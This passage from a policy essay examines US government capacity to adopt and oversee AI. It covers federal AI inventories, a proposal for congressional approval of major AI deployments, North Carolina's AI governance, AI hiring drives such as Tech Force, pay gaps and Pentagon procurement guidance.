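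Such checks could expose a justification that the agency's own evidence contradicts, which would make some bad decisions harder to defend. But they wouldn't reveal a motive that nobody wrote down. If Direct File ended because of industry meetings, an AI that read the Treasury's report would find only arguments about use and cost.

Broughel's objection weakens plans that rely on budgets and headcount more than it weakens Pahlka's account, which already depends on incentives. The compliance officers she describes demand all 300 security controls because they fear blame. She and Broughel would both expect hiring more of them to produce more paperwork.

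### Capacity for what purpose

A more capable government is also better at pursuing bad goals. Moynihan notes that the Trump administration is building capacity for immigration enforcement and surveillance while the IRS shrinks.

*Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Sidhu and Merluzzi, 2026), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, describes a milder version of this problem in federal AI. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, about twice as many as the year before. Sidhu and Merluzzi argue that a significant share of these uses look for fraud and rule-breaking, while eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion in benefits each year, partly because of paperwork. The agency that runs Medicare uses about 250 AI models to help review four to five million claims a day. Sidhu and Merluzzi contrast this with Wisconsin, which used AI to speed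 up occupational licensing. The state issued 35 percent more licenses in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period.

Sidhu and Merluzzi don't count how many federal uses target fraud and how many improve access, so the imbalance is an impression drawn from examples. Other changes may explain some of Wisconsin's increase. The argument about measurement is stronger. If a system catches more fraud but wrongly cuts off eligible people, counting AI tools or fraud cases will make it look like a success.

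The Revolving Door Project's *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (2026) argues that AI is making an already unaccountable administration harder to scrutinize. The group, a fierce critic of Trump, points out that the FBI listed 50 uses of AI in its public inventory, while its chief AI officer told a conference that the bureau had 139. Secrecy rules may explain some of the gap, but the public still can't judge the undisclosed uses.

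The Institute for Law and AI warns in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that a president could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that always obey. People in these jobs have their own values, must obey the law and can face prosecution, so they have reasons to resist illegal orders. The paper describes a hypothetical system that would combine data from many agencies, find possible crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. It might catch more criminals, but a president could also use it against political opponents.

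Under the proposal, Congress would ban AI by default in certain areas, such as criminal investigations and domestic military deployments. The president would have to submit each planned system, with its safeguards and test results, for a vote in Congress. Narrow AI tools and testing would be exempt. LawAI concedes that with this requirement, a gridlocked Congress could cripple state capacity, and recommends giving lawmakers their own office of AI experts.

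Pahlka's version of capacity holds up fairly well against this danger because she wants officials to use more judgment, and officials who use judgment can also refuse an illegal order. The danger is greater when a government gains capacity by replacing those officials. Keeping government weak wouldn't remove the danger, since the Medicaid example shows that politicians can deliberately use poor service to do harm.

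### Capacity-building as delay

People who want binding AI rules now can object that building capacity postpones them. Radical optionality openly postpones heavy regulation. A legislature that has funded a testing center and ordered some inventories can tell voters it is dealing with AI, even if nobody has gained any protection.

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, call this risk "legitimacy before protection". They studied North Carolina's governance of its own AI systems, so their evidence applies to regulating AI companies only by analogy. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after it released a plan in July 2026. They also analyzed 49 documents from 19 states, using AI models to suggest codes that researchers then checked.

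The state already requires agencies to list and monitor their AI systems and to notify people whom a system may affect, but the policy by its own terms creates no enforceable right. The researchers found no measure in force that gives people a specific right to challenge an AI-assisted decision or have it corrected. Claimants can still use ordinary benefits appeals, but those who don't know that AI was involved have little reason to question its role.

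Lack of capacity is part of the explanation. One council member said that some commitments "would require too much effort and human capacity" from the people who would have to carry them out. An existing office can compile an inventory, but a complaints process needs new staff and legal authority. Politics also matters, because the governor can order an inventory alone, whereas enforceable rights need the legislature, where two relevant bills have not moved since 2025. One member said industry was "begging for guardrails", but also reported hearing more from vendors than from constituents. Another warned that the big AI companies had "enormous influence". Gaikwad and colleagues add that capacity depends on budgets, so a staff shortage can itself be a political choice.

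Nine interviews can't show how much each cause contributed, and officials may prefer to blame a lack of staff. The researchers spoke to different people before and after the plan, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had changed their mind, and they interviewed no residents affected by the systems. They don't claim to have shown that legitimacy is replacing protection.

People who emphasize state capacity can reply that a binding law doesn't guarantee prompt protection either. The European Union legislated rights to challenge AI decisions, then delayed the duties for many high-risk systems until December 2027. But rights in a statute are harder to remove than rights in guidance. US federal guidance in 2024 told agencies to notify people about AI and let them opt out, and the Trump administration dropped both requirements a year later without needing a vote in Congress.

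North Carolina's own deadlines will help show whether the state is working toward protection or postponing it. A public feedback system is due in December 2026, and disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions is due in March 2027. If the state is serious about protection, the researchers expect the feedback system to name who receives a complaint and what that office can do about it. They expect officials to cite the plan itself as a reason to wait if legitimacy is replacing protection.

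## What technologists can do inside government

Pahlka and her allies conclude from the capacity argument that technologists who want better AI policy should consider joining government to carry it out. Direct File shows that political appointees can end a project however good its engineers are. But under any administration, agencies have to buy AI, test it and hire people who understand it.

Suppose a state benefits office wants AI to sort incoming claims. A product manager, who is responsible for making software useful, would start by watching claims processors work. They might find that most of the delay comes from an identity check that AI wouldn't speed up. If sorting is the problem, someone has to write the requirements. A useful requirement limits the share of valid claims that the system may wrongly hold back and states how the office will measure it, whereas almost any vendor could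 meet a requirement to "use AI to prioritize claims." To judge the bids, a technologist can run each vendor's system on old claims whose correct outcome the office knows, then repeat the test whenever the winning vendor changes its model.

If somebody objects that the law requires a person to open every claim, a technologist working with a lawyer can trace that rule to its source and find out whether the legislature or the agency imposed it, or whether it exists at all. Running evaluations is a much larger part of a technologist's job in an office that oversees AI companies, such as CAISI.

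### Letting specialists choose specialists

Government sometimes turns away people who could do this work. In 2017 the Defense Digital Service, a technology team at the Pentagon, held a contest to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team encouraged him to apply for a job. As Pahlka tells it, Cable's resume listed the programming tools he had used, such as Angular and Node.js, while the job description called for "a wide range of knowledge of computer requirements and techniques." The personnel officer saw no connection and rejected him in the first round. When the team asked the personnel office to speak to him, someone there advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then reapply.

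Cable got the job after increasingly senior officials intervened. Most applicants have no such allies, so it is hard to know how many good ones the same screening rejects.

Pahlka blames the cascade of rigidity. Reformers wrote the civil service laws to stop politicians from giving jobs to their friends. Agencies decided that the safest way to show fairness was to let only personnel staff assess candidates until the final step, because outside specialists might introduce bias or miss a procedure. Data scientists now assess other data scientists so rarely that many officials wrongly think it is illegal. The system ends up favoring applicants who know an insider, which the laws were meant to prevent.

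The US Digital Service and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, have piloted a hiring process in which specialists assess job candidates. Pahlka reports better hires and more satisfied managers, but gives no figures. The process takes time from specialists whom an understaffed agency can hardly spare, though hiring the wrong person would probably be worse.

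Changing job titles is easier. Michael Boyce, director of the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, complained that agencies advertise AI jobs under the title "IT specialist," which many AI experts don't understand. His team advertised for an "artificial intelligence technology expert" instead, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent*.

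### The hiring surge of 2023–24

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI launched an "AI talent surge." The Office of Personnel Management gave agencies "direct hire authority" for six types of AI job, letting them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates.

Many people applied for federal technology jobs. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reports that two fellowship programs received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles in two weeks. The programs planned to hire 114 technologists that year. The US Digital Service drew 3,109 new applicants and hired 23.

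By the end of March 2024, the surge had brought in at least 172 people. The total had passed 200 by July, according to a White House fact sheet cited by Government Executive (2024). These figures include "AI-enabling" staff, which covers lawyers and recruiters as well as engineers. Agencies outside the Pentagon planned to hire more than 500 others by September 2025 and said they needed over 350 beyond those.

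An executive at Accenture Federal Services, a government contractor, told Government Executive that the numbers were impressive given the competition for talent. Pahlka called the results "middling." Many applicants were surely unqualified, but the number of applications suggests that the main obstacle was inside the agencies. Only about 30 percent of the AI job announcements used direct hire authority. Some jobs may have fallen outside the six types, but the low figure also fits the pattern of the FISMA case, where officials had discretion and didn't use it.

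An agency with no technologists may not realize it needs them. Pahlka thinks many agencies didn't know what they would use AI for. They had outsourced so much of their work that they asked their vendors, and ended up signing new contracts instead of hiring people.

The new recruits were also easy to fire. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* reports that agencies posted about a quarter of their AI-specific job listings from 2024 onward. Many of the people they hired were therefore still on probation when mass firings began in February 2025.

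### Tech Force

The Trump administration began its own recruitment drive in December 2025, when OPM launched the US Tech Force. The program places early-career technologists in agencies for two years and aims for 1,000 people in its first cohort. By May 2026 it had hired roughly 200, but only 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November. OPM still expects to reach its goal.

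The Energy Department's chief information officer said that onboarding takes too long even after Tech Force has found a candidate. Pete Waterman directs the government's security approval program for cloud services. In August he wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference, which gives eligible veterans an advantage in federal hiring, had made it difficult to hire for Tech Force. He was temporarily placed on administrative leave because of the post. Pahlka's enablement depends on officials saying which rules hinder their work, and few will do so if they expect to be punished.

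If OPM keeps placing 500 people a year and everyone leaves after two years, Tech Force will level off at about 1,000 people. That would be useful, but many would leave just as they were starting to understand their agency, and the claims processor in California still felt like "the new guy" after 17 years.

The older US Digital Corps also offers two-year fellowships, but they lead to permanent jobs. It graduated its largest class yet in July (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). A House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent posts (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

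Most of this recruitment targets young people. In August OPM set a government-wide goal that at least 33 percent of external hires be early in their careers, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*. Recent graduates can write software and run tests, but they will find it harder to overrule a compliance officer or persuade an agency to abandon a bad contract. Some of the thousands of technologists who have left the government in this period could have done both.

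Experienced people who don't want to leave their companies might serve part-time. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes a "Tech Force Reserve" that would use their skills without interrupting their careers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) makes a related case about emergencies, when "days matter" but federal hiring typically takes months. Many people with the right expertise work for AI companies, so an agency would have to keep them away from decisions about their own employers.

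### How much pay matters

The usual explanation for the shortage is pay. When agencies were naming their first chief AI officers, they could offer at most $212,100 a year. The median package for the same job in the private sector was around $300,000, according to Axios, and the lowest salary listed on the jobs website Glassdoor was higher than the federal maximum. The task force conceded that government cannot match private pay for technical roles. OPM (2024) responded by reminding agencies of the incentive payments and flexible working arrangements they could already offer.

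Pahlka replies that very high salaries go to people who build AI models, while government mostly needs people who can use existing ones. The best new uses of AI often come from people with modest technical skills who know a problem well and are curious enough to experiment. She would prioritize product managers and people who can improve an agency's data. Many more people can do these jobs, and the salaries are easier for government to match.

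This is persuasive for a benefits office, but much less so for overseeing AI companies. CAISI needs people who can find dangerous abilities in a frontier model, and AI companies want to hire the same people. A technologist who joins CAISI instead of one of those companies gives up much more pay than a product manager who joins a state agency.

### Buying AI

Most government software comes from contractors, so a technologist can do a lot of good by helping an agency buy well. When Pahlka worked at California's Employment Development Department in 2020, she told a colleague that only a handful of its 5,000 staff understood how its computer systems worked. The colleague replied that a handful understood individual pieces, but nobody understood how they fitted together. Many staff did understand the request for proposals for a new system, because the department had been working on that purchase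 for 11 years.

The department knew how to buy software but not how its own software worked. Without that knowledge, it is hard to know what to ask for or whether a bid would fix the problem. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that AI has made software much cheaper to write, but government contracts don't reflect this, and she expects it to be decades before government pays less.

In 2020 the Pentagon tried to fix its procurement rules by creating the Software Acquisition Pathway, which lets programs release software in small, frequent updates instead of buying it like a ship or a tank. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the pathway and its related guidance give staff enough direction to buy AI. The paper uses two invented programs. One is an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to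 a human operator, and the other is a flight planner that calculates fuel-efficient routes without machine learning.

They took both programs through the planning phase, in which staff write the documents that will govern the project, and looked at data, testing, cybersecurity, updates and human oversight. For each topic, they checked whether the guidance required particular content, assigned responsibility or specified what should trigger a decision. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it did, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if it offered nothing useful.

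The existing guidance was generally good enough for the flight planner. For the targeting system, only the guidance on testing was rated "explicit," and the other four areas were rated "partial." Programs have to protect their data, for example, but nothing clearly requires them to set a quality standard for labeling it. They also don't have to record which version of the data produced which model. If the system picked a wrong target, the team might not be able to tell whether an attacker had tampered with the data or the software had a bug. Under federal guidance, programs should monitor AI after they buy it, but there is no set limit on how far performance can fall before they must retrain the model.

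Lugo and Davis call this a "policy-to-artifact gap," where the artifacts are the planning documents. The Pentagon has plenty of AI policy, but a program office may have to assemble it from 20 documents. Even the good rating for testing depends on supplementary guidance that an office could overlook.

The study analyzes rules and does not measure results. One person assigned all the ratings, both programs were hypothetical, and the analysis stopped before any software was built. A good program office might fill the gaps itself. Still, comparing the two programs is a sensible way to separate AI-specific problems from general vagueness in the pathway.

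Lugo and Davis want the Pentagon to add a route for AI programs with more specific requirements, including an annex on training data. Judging by Pahlka's account, officials could turn the annex into another checklist that every project must complete. But if the requirements stay vague, an office without an AI specialist won't know what to demand from a contractor. A well-written annex could help all programs with this, rather than just the one a specialist could help.

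### Implementation or policy ideas

Some recruiters openly rank implementation above policy. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, tells applicants in its job advertisement *Chief AI Architect*, "This isn't about writing policy; it's about shipping capability." The person hired will build systems for training and running models and lead engineers who work alongside military users. The advertisement is meant to promote the job, however, and the Pentagon study suggests that the department also needs people who can write better policy.

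After Pahlka's *Recoding America* came out, people told her its recommendations were "ideas without a constituency," so she started the Recoding America Fund to build support for them. The fund wants government to hire and keep the right people, free them from needless procedure, give them suitable systems, and let them test and adjust programs instead of planning everything in advance. In North Carolina, the legislature asked the state's human resources director to propose a completely new civil service system, and the fund is supporting fellows who are helping to design it. Pahlka sees such state projects as practice for when "larger policy windows" open in Washington.

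By Pahlka's account, the US has not meaningfully reformed its civil service since 1947, and government tends to change in a crisis, such as the failure of HealthCare.gov. Lawmakers then have little time to design an institution, so they are likely to use a proposal that somebody has already prepared. This is the best argument for working on policy ideas. A good proposal can also help more of government than a good employee can. The Defense Digital Service had to fight to get one hacker hired, whereas a change in hiring rules could help every agency.

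The hiring surge shows the limits of this argument. Direct hire authority was a good idea, and the government adopted it quickly, but most job announcements didn't use it. People who have worked inside an agency are more likely to foresee that.

The two kinds of work also overlap. The Institute for Progress builds capacity largely by writing policy, such as its plan for CAISI, which sets out the staff the center needs and what they would cost. The fund's fellows in North Carolina are also designing policy, but from within the state's reform effort.

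Working in government probably won't transform a technologist's career. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers, perhaps partly because some were already chief information officers when they took on the role. The finding is weak evidence about a 25-year-old engineer, whose career is easier to redirect.

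Technologists' return to industry can create conflicts of interest. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, left in 2026 to return to the software contractor Palantir, according to Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*. Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argues that AI companies hire former officials to obtain weak regulation and lucrative contracts. People who move between industry and government can also bring government expertise it would otherwise lack. The risk of a conflict is greatest for those who judge bids or test models, because they may later work for a company they are assessing.

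Implementation work suits people who can build or test software, enjoy fixing a particular service, and can tolerate slow approvals. Before accepting a post, a technologist should ask whether their manager can change a requirement or reject a bid, and whether the project would survive a change of leadership, because without that backing they may spend two years on paperwork.

Policy work suits people who write clearly, understand law and budgets, and can wait years for an opening. It makes more sense than implementation when the relevant agency is hostile to its own experts, as when the White House removed CAISI's director after four days, because a proposal can be held outside government until politics changes. For someone early in their career who could do either, implementation is probably the better start, because moving from running a program to writing about it is easier than learning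 from outside why the last proposal failed.
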